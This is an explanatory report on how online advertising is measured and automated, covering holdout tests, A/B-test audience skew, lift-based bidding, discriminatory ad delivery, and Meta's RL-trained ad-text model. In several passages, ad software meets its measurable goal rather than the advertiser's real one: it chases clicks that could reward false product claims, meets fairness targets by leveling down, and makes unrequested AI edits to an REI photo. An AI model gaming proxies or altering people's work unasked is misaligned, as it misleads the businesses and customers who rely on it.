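Slow effects are harder to measure. Someone might see an ad for boots in June and buy them in October, long after most tests have ended. The retailer in the earlier example could follow both groups for another month. Suppose each group would make 9,000 more purchases in that month anyway and the ads cause another 100. The estimated effect rises from 1,000 sales to 1,100, but the margin of error grows from 280 to about 385, so the retailer still can't tell whether the ads had any delayed effect.

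Delayed benefits do not necessarily make up for a poor short-term result. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off?* discusses a University of Chicago study that estimated the long-term returns of television advertising for 288 brands. At least 11.2% of the brands had a clearly positive long-term return, and by the researchers' calculations more than two thirds had a positive return at some point. Advertising can also let a brand charge higher prices, a benefit that a count of purchases would miss. But a short test can also overstate the sales that ads cause. If an ad persuades someone to buy boots this week instead of next month, the test counts an extra sale when there is none.

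Since experiments are slow and expensive, some companies run them occasionally and use the results to correct their daily attribution figures. In the example with two million people, a quarter of the credited sales were incremental, so the retailer could multiply later figures by 0.25 until it runs another test. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes a working advertising system that uses a more elaborate version of this method, turning a small number of experiments into daily corrections and using them to divide the budget. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* suggests routinely withholding ads from a random part of every audience, then using the accumulated results to predict each person's response. These corrections can become outdated between experiments. If the software started to favor people with shoes already in their baskets, the incremental share could easily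 fall from a quarter to a tenth. A more direct remedy is to make incremental sales the algorithm's goal.

### Why an A/B test may not compare like with like

Advertisers and researchers often use a platform's A/B tests to find out which of two ads works better. The platform splits the audience at random, and people in each half can see only one of the ads. But the algorithm then selects, separately for each ad, which people in that half see it. Researchers call the resulting difference in audiences divergent delivery.

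Braun and Schwartz use the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote beautiful gardens or gardens that save water. With some invented numbers, the test could go like this:

| | Beauty ad | Water-saving ad |
|---|---|---|
| Keen gardeners | 10 of 200 respond (5%) | 32 of 800 respond (4%) |
| Everyone else | 8 of 800 respond (1%) | 1 of 200 responds (0.5%) |
| Total | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |

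The beauty ad does better with both groups, but the water-saving ad wins the test by a wide margin because the algorithm showed it mostly to keen gardeners. The landscaper sees only the bottom row, so she might redesign her brochures and website around saving water, which is the weaker message.

The Detroit test, which Braun and Schwartz ran with the city in 2018, gives evidence that different ads reach different audiences. It used 14 ads, 12 of them recruiting for city jobs, and reached 96,150 people on Facebook and Instagram in three weeks. The city set the same broad target audience for every ad, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. Differences of this size might not matter much by themselves. But Braun and Schwartz argue that gender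 is just what Facebook let them see, and that audiences could differ more in the traits the algorithm uses.

Burtch and colleagues had access to those traits and found that the audiences do differ. In 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded the threshold that almost none exceeded in the holdout tests. Many advertisers had given the two campaigns different goals or budgets, which would produce different audiences. But the audiences still differed when both campaigns had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding. In those tests, 14.4% of differences exceeded the threshold when the goal was conversions, compared with about 5% when the goal was awareness, which requires less prediction of how each person will behave.

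The two teams agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether divergent delivery is a problem. Burtch and colleagues regard it as intentional and useful. If the landscaper only wants to know which ad will get more responses on Facebook, where the algorithm will keep choosing the audience, the water-saving ad is the right choice. That is a fair answer for an advertiser on one platform, but it doesn't help a business that wants to use the result elsewhere. It is also a poor guide to profit, because the A/B test counts attributed conversions, whether or not the ad caused them. An ad credited with 100 sales that caused 20 of them would win the test against an ad credited with 80 that caused 40.

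Adding a holdout group for each ad shows how many sales that ad caused. But the ads still reach different audiences, so the landscaper couldn't tell whether the message or the audience made the difference.

Burtch and colleagues found a way to make the audiences similar. The advertiser has to give both ads the same budget, bidding, schedule and audience, choose the placement by hand, show each person the ad about once, and ask the software to reach as many people as possible instead of finding buyers. In effect, this switches off most of the automation, including the part the advertiser normally pays for. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. A search through two more years found another 17, and one further test, deliberately set up this way, also showed no imbalance.

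Marketing researchers have made the same mistake as advertisers. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, criticize them for describing these studies as if the platforms had shown the ads to people at random. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), which summarizes Braun and Schwartz's work, objects only to presenting A/B test results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to using the tests.

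### The claim about Meta's Shops ads

In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleged that the company had overstated the value of sales from Shops ads, which lead to shops inside Facebook and Instagram. He had worked on these ads until Meta dismissed him that February. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads*, his complaint to a London employment tribunal says that Meta included shipping fees and taxes in the revenue from Shops ads but not from its standard ads. Meta's data scientists allegedly found in early 2024 that this had inflated the return on ad spending by 17% to 19%, and that without it Shops ads did no better than standard ads. The complaint also accuses Meta of subsidizing the bids for Shops ads by as much as 100%, so that they appeared more often.

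An error like this could go undetected in a holdout test. If Meta recorded each $100 order of boots as $118, it would overstate sales in both groups, and the difference between them, by 18%. The error could also cause automated bidding to overspend. With a target return of 250%, the shoe shop's software could spend an average of $47.20 on a sale recorded as $118, although the shop has only $45 to spend.

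In a statement to Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’*, Meta called allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices "without merit" and said it had full confidence in its performance reviews. Purkayastha had asked for interim relief, a temporary order that would have given him his job back while the case continued. The London Central Employment Tribunal dismissed that request in a single sentence in *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025) and made no finding on whether Meta inflated the returns.

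## Experiments on the goal: what algorithms do with instructions and omissions

Most advertisers want profit, but bidding software needs a goal it can measure, such as clicks, sign-ups or attributed purchases. Researchers can test different goals by keeping the rest of the campaign the same and counting the customers each version brings in.

### Optimizing for clicks or for purchases

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It tested what advertisers gain by telling Meta about purchases on their websites. Without that data, Meta's software can't learn who buys, so an advertiser would have to choose a goal that Meta can observe in its apps, such as clicks.

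The experiment used live campaigns whose goal was purchases. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, the software instead targeted people likely to click. Both versions used the same data about each person and differed only in the outcome they predicted. Each had a holdout group.

The sample included advertisers that hadn't chosen to run tests. According to *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2023), a presentation of an earlier version of the work, Meta sent a notice in 31 languages to nearly every advertiser that had recently used this kind of campaign and included all those that didn't opt out. About 94% of them stayed in the sample.

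The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 when the goal was purchases. The median loss from switching to clicks would raise it to $49.93, an increase of 31%. For $1,000, an advertiser would get 20 incremental customers instead of 26. The shoe shop keeps $45 from each sale before advertising, so if each customer bought once, it would make about $7 per customer with the purchase goal and lose about $5 with the click goal.

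Results varied much more between advertisers than between goals. In the presentation's estimates, $1,000 of ads with the purchase goal brought in about 5 extra customers at the 10th percentile of advertisers and 190 at the 90th. Based on purchases six months later, an extra long-term customer cost 16% more with the click goal. Small advertisers lost more than large ones from switching to the click goal.

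The experiment switched only a small share of traffic, so it can't show what would happen to ad prices if every advertiser lost its purchase data. Meta also benefits from the finding, since privacy rules threaten its access to that data. But the sample was large and randomly assigned, so the result is strong evidence that the goal matters. Purchases are an imperfect stand-in for extra customers, but a much better one than clicks.

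Optimizing for a step before the sale can still make sense for a business with few sales. In tests by the measurement firm Haus, campaigns that optimized for steps such as adding a product to the basket brought in 14% less incremental revenue per dollar than campaigns that optimized for purchases. The gap was only 5% for brands with fewer than 5,000 purchases a week. Customers add products to their baskets more often than they buy, so the software has more examples to learn from. The campaigns that optimized for earlier steps also spent 85% less per day, which probably improved their results, since the first dollars in a campaign tend to buy the cheapest results.

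Some goals are easy to meet but worth little to the advertiser. Suppose a law firm counts every completed contact form as a conversion. Its software can spend $10,000 on 100 forms from people with real cases, 20 of whom become clients, or on 400 forms from people who mostly want free advice, 4 of whom become clients. The software buys the 400 because its goal is to get forms. Each form then costs $25 instead of $100, but each client costs $2,500 instead of $500.

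People who manage this kind of campaign often complain of worthless leads, including forms filled in by bots. The evidence is mostly their own accounts, so it's hard to say how common the problem is. The usual remedy is to tell the software which leads became clients and make new clients the goal, but the firm may not know for months who became a client, and 20 clients give the software far less to learn from than 400 forms.

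Platforms have started to offer goals closer to what a business wants. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* lists profit and predicted lifetime value among the goals advertisers can set for Meta's software. Swipe Insight's *Meta launches new tools to optimize ad campaigns for business value* describes the profit option as a test in which advertisers send Meta their margins. Optimizing for profit would discourage sales that cost more than they earn, but the software could still target people who would have bought without the ad.

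### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) proposed lift-based bidding, in which software bids according to how much an ad changes a person's chance of buying. The paper's example uses two people, but it works the same way with 1,000 of each kind. A loyal customer has a 4% chance of buying with the ad and 3% without it. An undecided person has a 2% chance with the ad and 0.1% without it. An advertiser pays a buying tool $100 for each purchase credited to its ads, and the highest rival bid for every impression is $3.50.

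An ordinary bidder sets its bid by multiplying $100 by the chance of a purchase after the ad. It bids $4 for each loyal customer and $2 for each undecided person, so it wins only the loyal customers. A lift-based bidder might bid $2 for each loyal customer and $3.80 for each undecided person, and win only the undecided people.

| | Ordinary bidding | Lift-based bidding |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the ad | 1,000 loyal customers | 1,000 undecided people |
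| Purchases by both groups | 41 | 50 |
| Purchases credited to the ad | 40 | 20 |
| Advertiser pays the buying tool | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Buying tool pays for impressions | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Buying tool's profit or loss | $500 profit | $1,500 loss |

With lift-based bidding, the advertiser gets more purchases and pays half as much, but the buying tool loses money. A company that earns its revenue from credited purchases therefore has no reason to bid this way, even if it can predict lift perfectly.

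Xu and colleagues proved that the conflict is general when two tools compete in second-price auctions and the last ad a person saw gets all the credit. Under these conditions, the lift-based tool always has the higher cost per credited purchase. Suppose the ordinary tool bids α times the chance of a purchase. When the lift-based tool wins, it pays that bid, so its cost per credited purchase is α. When the ordinary tool wins, it pays the lift-based tool's lower bid, so its cost per credited purchase is below α.

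Their remedy is to change how much credit the tool gets for each purchase. A loyal customer's purchase would earn it a quarter of the usual credit, because the ad accounts for one percentage point of the customer's 4% chance of buying. An undecided person's purchase would earn 95% of the usual credit. The tool would then make the most money by bidding on lift.

They tested lift-based bidding on Yahoo's buying tool with five advertisers. Yahoo split users at random into three equal groups, one with no ads, one with ordinary bidding and one with lift-based bidding. The two bidders got equal budgets and spent all of them. The totals for the five advertisers were:

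| | No ads | Ordinary bidding | Lift-based bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and other desired actions | 10,405 | 11,811 | 14,077 |
| Actions the ads caused | None | 1,406 | 3,672 |
| Actions credited to the ads | None | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Cost of the impressions | None | $57,009 | $62,291 |

The two bidders had the same number of credited actions because their budgets were equal and each advertiser paid a fixed price per credited action. An advertiser that looked only at its account would have seen no difference between them, although one caused more than twice as many actions as the other. About 90% of the extra actions came from two of the five advertisers, and for one of the others the difference of 32 actions was well within the margin of error. The test shows that lift-based bidding can work very well, but five campaigns are too few to show how well it usually works.

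Predicting lift is harder than predicting purchases because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad. The software has to learn from people who saw the ad and people who didn't, and past bidding determined who was in each group. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be in their group. If past campaigns reached 90% of a store's regular visitors and 10% of everyone else, each regular visitor who saw the ad would count as about 1.1 people, and anyone else who saw it would count as 10. The correction works only if the available data explain who saw the ads, and the Facebook studies described earlier give reason to doubt that the data usually do.

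Moriwaki and colleagues tried the method in a campaign for a Japanese electronics retailer, where a conversion was a visit to a shop. It produced 46% fewer clicks than ordinary bidding and 0.9% more visits per user, though the difference in visits was too small to distinguish from chance. The cost per visit fell by 70%. But the visits counted include those of people who would have come anyway, so a bidder could also lower the cost per visit by spending less on each user, as this one did.

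In a second test, described in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022) divided users of a Japanese buying tool into five groups of about 267,000 for a department store's campaign. One group saw no ads. Compared with that group, visits were 0.4% higher with ordinary bidding and between 1.5% and 1.8% higher with three kinds of lift-based bidding. The standard errors were about 1.6 percentage points, so it isn't clear that any of the ads increased visits.

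The paper nevertheless reports that lift-based bidding cut the cost of an extra visit by almost 98%. Each lift-based bidder had a tenth of the ordinary bidder's budget and an estimated effect more than four times as large, so its estimated cost per extra visit was a little over 2% of the ordinary bidder's. The effects are too uncertain for this figure to be reliable.

Moriwaki and colleagues also explain why lift-based bidding had not spread. Companies that run buying tools charge for clicks or attributed conversions, which are easy to count. To charge for lift, they would have to agree with the advertiser on an estimate of something neither can observe. The paper's system avoids this problem by multiplying the predicted lift by the chance of a click, so that it still gets enough clicks for the company running it to be paid.

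### Meta's incremental attribution setting

In 2025 Meta began offering a version of this idea as a setting called Incremental Attribution. An advertiser who switches it on asks the software to find and report conversions that the ads caused. According to AdExchanger, Meta predicts which conversions are incremental using a model trained on thousands of past campaigns, and doesn't withhold ads from anyone to do so.

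Unlike Xu and colleagues' buying tool, Meta usually charges for impressions and gets paid whichever person sees the ad, so it can afford to offer the setting. But the reported conversions are still the seller's predictions, and an advertiser needs a separate holdout test to check them.

Meta's claims for the setting have varied. Search Engine Land reported an average improvement of 20% for early users, and Swipe Insight reported 46% for the worldwide release. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, Meta's finance chief said the setting increased incremental conversions by 24% over standard attribution and already accounted for billions of dollars of spending a year.

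In independent tests between July 2024 and June 2025, campaigns that used Meta's incremental attribution setting had an incremental return 0.80 times that of campaigns with standard attribution (80% interval 0.58 to 1.10), according to Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026). In tests over the following year, the ratio was 1.26 (80% interval 1.11 to 1.43). The evidence for the recent advantage is stronger than for the earlier disadvantage, because the earlier interval includes 1.

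Part of the change came from a different mix of brands. In the later period, brands that sell only directly to consumers had a ratio of 1.38, while those that also sell through other retailers had 1.02. Haus notes that the later tests included far more direct sellers. If the averages give every test equal weight, direct sellers made up about a quarter of the earlier tests and 70% of the later ones. With the earlier mix, the later ratio would have been about 1.10.

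Some tests ran both settings at the same time with equal budgets. Others ran only the new setting and compared the result with the same brand's tests of standard attribution, so a change in season or in the ads could affect the ratio. The evidence favors the new setting for brands that sell only through their own sites, but it's weak for other brands.

### Automated campaigns against manual ones

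The platforms publish many figures for how much automation improves results, and the comparison behind a figure matters as much as its size. Krueger's post for Google, *Google Ads auction-time bidding comes to Search Ads 360*, gives the example of AGL, an Australian energy company that got 19% more conversions at the same cost per conversion after switching from one kind of automated bidding to another. This result doesn't show how automated bidding compares with manual bidding.

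Meta reported that Advantage+ sales campaigns improved the return on ad spending by an average of 22% in 2025, according to PPC Land. Return on ad spending is normally calculated from attributed sales rather than incremental ones. PPC Land also reports that in July 2026 Meta gave the example of Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that used to set up its campaigns by hand and saw a 13% incremental lift in purchases after it adopted Advantage+. But Meta chose the example, and one brand's result is weak evidence about the average.

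The Haus tests from 2024 and early 2025 compared Advantage+ and manual campaigns for the same brands. Manual campaigns did better more often, and Advantage+ brought in an average of 12% less incremental revenue per dollar. Advantage+ also spent 18% less per day, but a smaller budget would normally make its return look better.

The result also depended on when Haus measured it. Halfway through the tests, Advantage+ was 9% ahead. It fell behind because manual campaigns brought in more of their sales later, including in the days after the ads stopped. This fits the idea that the automated campaigns found people who were already close to buying.

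Consistent with the early results, Meta's own reports showed a 2.4% higher attributed return for Advantage+ than for manual campaigns across the brands' accounts. But Haus estimates that for every $100 of sales Meta reported, manual campaigns brought in about $12 more real revenue than Advantage+ did.

Google recommends that advertisers run their own experiments, but its method leaves out the period when automated bidding is likely to do worst. Google's *Finding success with Smart Bidding* tells them to ignore at least the first two weeks and then run the experiment for at least 30 days. This is a fair way to estimate long-run performance, although advertisers also pay for the ads shown in the first two weeks.

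Comparisons across accounts control for much less. Search Engine Land's *There is no ‘best’ Google Ads bidding strategy, study finds* describes how the software company Optmyzr analyzed advertisers that used manual and automated bidding. The advertisers had chosen their own strategies. If a jeweler bids by hand and a phone shop uses automated bidding, a difference in their returns may come mostly from what they sell.

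Chinese platforms run large experiments on bidding software, but the published ones tend to compare a new algorithm with an old one. In a two-month test on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, a bidding model called Bid2X raised the value of sales by 4.65% and the return on investment by 2.44%, PPC Land reports. If the return is sales divided by ad spending, spending rose by about 2%. The existing system was also automated, so the test doesn't show the effect of adopting automated bidding. Field experiments that randomly assign advertisers to start using it would show that effect, but they are hard to find.

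Such an experiment would also have to account for competition between advertisers. If the shoe shop gets better bidding software and its rivals don't, some of its extra sales may be sales the rivals lost, and the gain could disappear once everyone has the software. *PlatformBid* (2026), a set of simulated tests for bidding algorithms, therefore includes a market in which all 48 advertisers use the same algorithm. It also includes a sale period in which some advertisers double their budgets, to check whether the others can still compete. Simulations depend on the behavior built into them, but they can reveal losses to other advertisers that one company's A/B test would miss.

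### Job ads that reached mostly men or mostly women

An advertiser's goal can also omit something the advertiser values or the law requires. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They set it to reach men and women equally, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were at least as likely as men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap.

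Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that young women's impressions are expensive because many advertisers want to reach them. Suppose the careers advertiser bids $1 per click, and a man and a woman each have a 1% chance of clicking, so each impression is worth 1 cent to the advertiser. If a clothing shop bids 0.8 cents for the man's impression and 1.2 cents for the woman's, only the man sees the careers ad. The software has followed its instructions, and no one intended to exclude women.

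Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, found that an ad's content also affects who sees it. They ran job ads on Facebook with identical target audiences. Ads for lumber jobs reached audiences up to 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached audiences up to 85% female. Price alone can't explain this difference, because if women were more expensive to reach, the cashier ads would also have had more difficulty reaching them.

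The researchers attribute the skew to software that predicts who will respond to each ad. To find out where the predictions came from, they made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw blank pictures but a computer could still read them. The audiences remained skewed, which means that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself and wasn't just reacting to the clicks of the first people who saw them.

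The two explanations are compatible. Ali and colleagues also found that ads with small budgets reached a larger share of men, as Lambrecht and Tucker's account would predict. But their remedies differ. More accurate predictions could reduce skew caused by stereotypes about who wants a job, but would not change the higher price of reaching women.

Limiting what advertisers can specify doesn't solve the problem either, because the software still chooses who sees an ad within the permitted audience. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts how platforms restricted the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads after reports that advertisers could use them to discriminate. Outside auditors have to use the aggregate reports that any advertiser gets to infer how the software chooses, and Meta doesn't report viewers' race.

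### Adding fairness to the goal

In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to change how its software delivers them. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. As Imana and colleagues explain, if men make up 50% of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads of any kind each person sees, but get 40% of an ad's impressions, the ad has a variance of 10%. This means 10% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

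While the ad runs, the system measures the variance and multiplies the advertiser's bid for each person by a factor meant to reduce that variance. The model that sets the factor receives a numerical summary of each person rather than their race or gender. To measure the variance, Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

The settlement gives Meta numerical targets. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, for example, the variance has to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and for 81% by race. Imana and colleagues found three ways to meet these targets without giving more people a fair chance to see the ads:

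- **Repeated impressions:** An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance, because the measure counts impressions instead of people.
- **Large ads:** Every ad counts equally, so Meta could leave out the biggest 19% of ads and still meet the 10% target for race. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the biggest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions.
- **Leveling down:** Showing the ad to fewer people in the favored group reduces the variance, even if nobody in the other group gains.

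Meta may not have used the gaps in the targets. An outside reviewer, paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, checks compliance using totals that Meta supplies. The reviewer gets no data on costs and doesn't run test ads.

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads in North Carolina, each with a one-day budget of $20. The ads were for things such as golf, hair products and colleges, and the researchers labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% for every ad without the system and below 10% for every ad with it.

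The team had to estimate the eligible audience by averaging the audiences of the ads that used the system. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Still, the estimate can't account for the whole difference, because very different ads had similar audiences once the system was on.

The improvement had drawbacks for both advertisers and users. With the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the number of people reached fell in both of the groups compared. The settlement set a goal for the balance of the audience but not for its size, and the software met that goal partly by reaching fewer people.

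Imana and colleagues avoided this loss by dividing an ad's budget between demographic groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Advertisers could also see how this method worked, whereas Meta doesn't tell them how its system changes their bids.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the settlement's targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black, close to the share they estimated for the eligible audience. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label.

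## Generated ads and end-to-end automation: experiments and incidents

In the experiments described so far, people made the ads and software chose who saw them. Meta and Google now offer tools that also write the text, create or alter the images, and pick the version each person sees. The best evidence on these tools is a large experiment on ad text. Much of the rest comes from businesses that found unrequested changes in their ads.

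### From product page to next ad

Suppose the shoe shop wants to sell $100 boots on Instagram and leaves the whole job to Meta's software. The full loop would work like this:

1. The software reads the shop's page for the boots and collects the photo, the price and any offers.
2. A language model writes several versions of the text, and an image model makes several pictures, for instance by placing the boots on a snowy street.
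3. The ad system shows the versions to different people and records who clicks and who buys.
4. It shows the more successful versions more often.
5. The results become training data, and the retrained models produce more ads like the successful ones.

Meta's ad terms from August 2025 already allowed the first step, crawling advertisers' websites, according to Kubicki (2026) in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*. Meta advertises the second, third and fourth steps. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads*, describes tools that generate many variations to find the best fit.

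The fifth step, retraining, has the widest effect because it changes the model for every advertiser, while the fourth changes only the shop's own campaign. Phrases that sold boots can then appear in a furniture seller's ads. There is less public evidence for this step, and most of it comes from a single paper about ad text.

### Training a language model on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a model for Text Generation, a feature of the company's ad-buying tool. The advertiser types an ad, the model suggests other versions, and the advertiser picks up to five to run. The advertiser can also edit or ignore the suggestions.

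Meta released the first model in November 2023. It was a small language model, Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate rewritten ads. A larger model had produced the rewrites by following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and a second version of the model was also trained on examples written by human contractors. The training included no information about which ads worked.

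To teach it that, the team first built a reward model, a program that scores a piece of text. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. The team paired up these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as the better of the two. The standard method for learning from such pairs assigns each text a score so that

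chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The team also trained a model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. Direct prediction has to account for differences between products, since an ad for a free game may get more clicks than an ad for a sofa, however well written the sofa ad is. Comparing texts in pairs avoids this problem, but the ad system may still have shown the two texts to different kinds of people (divergent delivery).

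The language model then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise, on average,

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of the imitation model it started from. Without a penalty on drift, the model could produce strange text that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write ads that are too long. The weights β and α set how much each penalty counts. The team named the resulting model AdLlama.

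This was one round of training on old results, mostly from before the tool existed. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of generated ads back into the model repeatedly.

### What the experiment found

The team tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. It then counted views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for all the ads that the advertisers created during the test and that asked people to do something, such as buy or sign up.

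| | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | About 3.1% | About 3.3% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The click rate rose by 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so AdLlama probably did increase clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The number of views and the number of separate ads didn't change.

The experiment compared two AI models and had no group with only human-written text. An advertiser deciding whether to use generated text at all would want to compare AdLlama with such a group.

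It's also unclear how much of the gain came from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama made 18.5% more variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give the ad system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The 6.7% gain is still useful to Meta, which cares about the tool as a whole, but it may not be a reliable measure of how well the model writes.

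A gain for the advertisers in the test could also shrink once every advertiser has the tool. If a click is worth $2 to the shoe shop, an impression with a 3.1% chance of a click is worth 6.2 cents. At 3.3% it is worth 6.6 cents, so the shop can outbid rivals whose ads haven't improved. If the rivals' ads improve by the same proportion, everyone bids more for the same impressions and the price rises. The shop gets more clicks, but each one costs about as much as before, and Meta collects the extra money.

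The experiment can't measure this because advertisers using either model bid against each other and against everyone outside the test. According to *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026), the average price per ad in the US and Canada rose by 23% in the third quarter of 2026. Better ads may have contributed, but so may stronger demand or better targeting.

### Clicks and sales

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that data on them would have been much noisier. They also measured the result in clicks, so the experiment can't show whether clicks were a good stand-in.

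Suppose the shoe shop's original text gives the price of the boots, and the generated text leaves it out. More people click to find out, and fewer of them buy:

| | Original text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Clicks | 3,100 | 3,300 |
| Share of clickers who buy | 5% | 4% |
| Sales | 155 | 132 |
| Cost per sale | $38.71 | $45.45 |

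The generated text gets a 6% higher click rate, but the shop makes 23 fewer sales. The shop has $45 from each sale to spend, so the change turns a small profit into a small loss. It would break even on the change only if at least 4.7% of the people who clicked bought something.

These numbers are invented, and AdLlama's texts may well have sold more. Someone who never clicks on the boots ad is less likely to buy the boots, and many ways of getting more clicks, such as clearer wording, should also help sales. But in the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, aiming for clicks instead of purchases raised the median cost of an extra customer by 31%. That result is a reason for caution, though it's only indirect evidence about text because the experiment changed who saw the ads, not their wording.

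The training goal also didn't include accuracy. If "waterproof" gets more clicks than "water-resistant", the reward model gives it a higher score even if the boots aren't waterproof. Jiang and colleagues say they also didn't optimize their model for creativity or the advertiser's preferred tone. In Text Generation, advertisers can catch false claims because no suggestion runs until they select it.

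### Generated pictures

A generated picture can go wrong in a way that text can't, by changing how the product looks, and customers may not notice until the parcel arrives. A test that counts purchases would miss the problem if it ended before the returns came in. For example, a picture that made a shop's boots look taller might raise sales from 100 pairs to 120. If customers then returned 30 of the 120, instead of the usual 5 of 100, the shop would be left with 90 sales instead of 95.

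*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Todri and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by human designers with ads that an image model made from scratch and ads that it only modified. The ads made from scratch did better than the human ones, but the modified ads did not. Ads became less effective when people learned that AI had been involved. The difference between creating and modifying ads matters here because the complaints against Meta are mostly about its software modifying ads that people had already finished.

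In July 2026, Meta updated its ad labels to give viewers more information about which ads contain AI-generated elements, whether from its own tools or others, according to *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (Hutchinson, 2026). The labels are for people who see the ad, so they don't help an advertiser who wants to check it beforehand.

### Is the whole campaign automated yet?

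In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to automate advertising completely by the end of 2026. A business would supply a budget and a picture of its product, and Meta's AI would make the whole ad, including text, images and video, and decide who should see it.

Meta has most of the tools it needs to automate advertising from end to end. Advantage+, which accounts for a little under a third of its ad revenue, already automates ad buying. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company began rolling out more tools for making ads, testing them and generating text.

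The remaining work seems to be joining the pieces. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October Meta was still testing tools for importing material, seeing which ads work and guiding advertisers through conversation. All three are meant for businesses where somebody still builds the campaign. An advertiser can now leave nearly every individual decision to Meta. In autumn 2026, Meta was close to its reported aim of a product that needs only a picture and a budget, but had not clearly reached it.

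Rijo reports that nearly 10 million advertisers used Meta's AI creative tools, citing the company's October 2026 earnings call. Like Google's count of advertisers with automated bidding, this figure doesn't measure spending. An advertiser that accepted one suggested headline could count the same as one that generates every ad. The count may also include advertisers that didn't choose the tools but had them switched on by Meta.

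### Changes nobody asked for

In June 2026, Reddit users noticed an Instagram ad from the American outdoor retailer REI that showed a racing bike with a second set of handlebars sticking out of the saddle. The bike was missing its left crank, and its chain ran above the front gear on one side and below it on the other. The original photo came from a professional shoot by the bike's maker, and the cyclist in it complained publicly about the changes to the picture and to her face.

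Carscoops' *Meta's AI Gave An REI Bike Ad Two Sets Of Handlebars* (2026) reports that REI blamed Meta for the faulty ad. REI said Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalization tool, which then altered the photo in some of its ads. REI apologized and stopped using the tool. Meta says advertisers can review AI-generated content before it runs. According to Carscoops, cyclists spotted the errors almost immediately, but REI took days to notice the backlash.

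Both companies could be right, because a retailer can have the chance to review ads that will run even without its approval. A retailer that doesn't know it is in the tool also has no reason to look. Reviewing everything would take a lot of time, since five texts, ten pictures and four formats make 200 combinations for one product. If the software tailored the picture to each viewer, there might not be a complete list to review.

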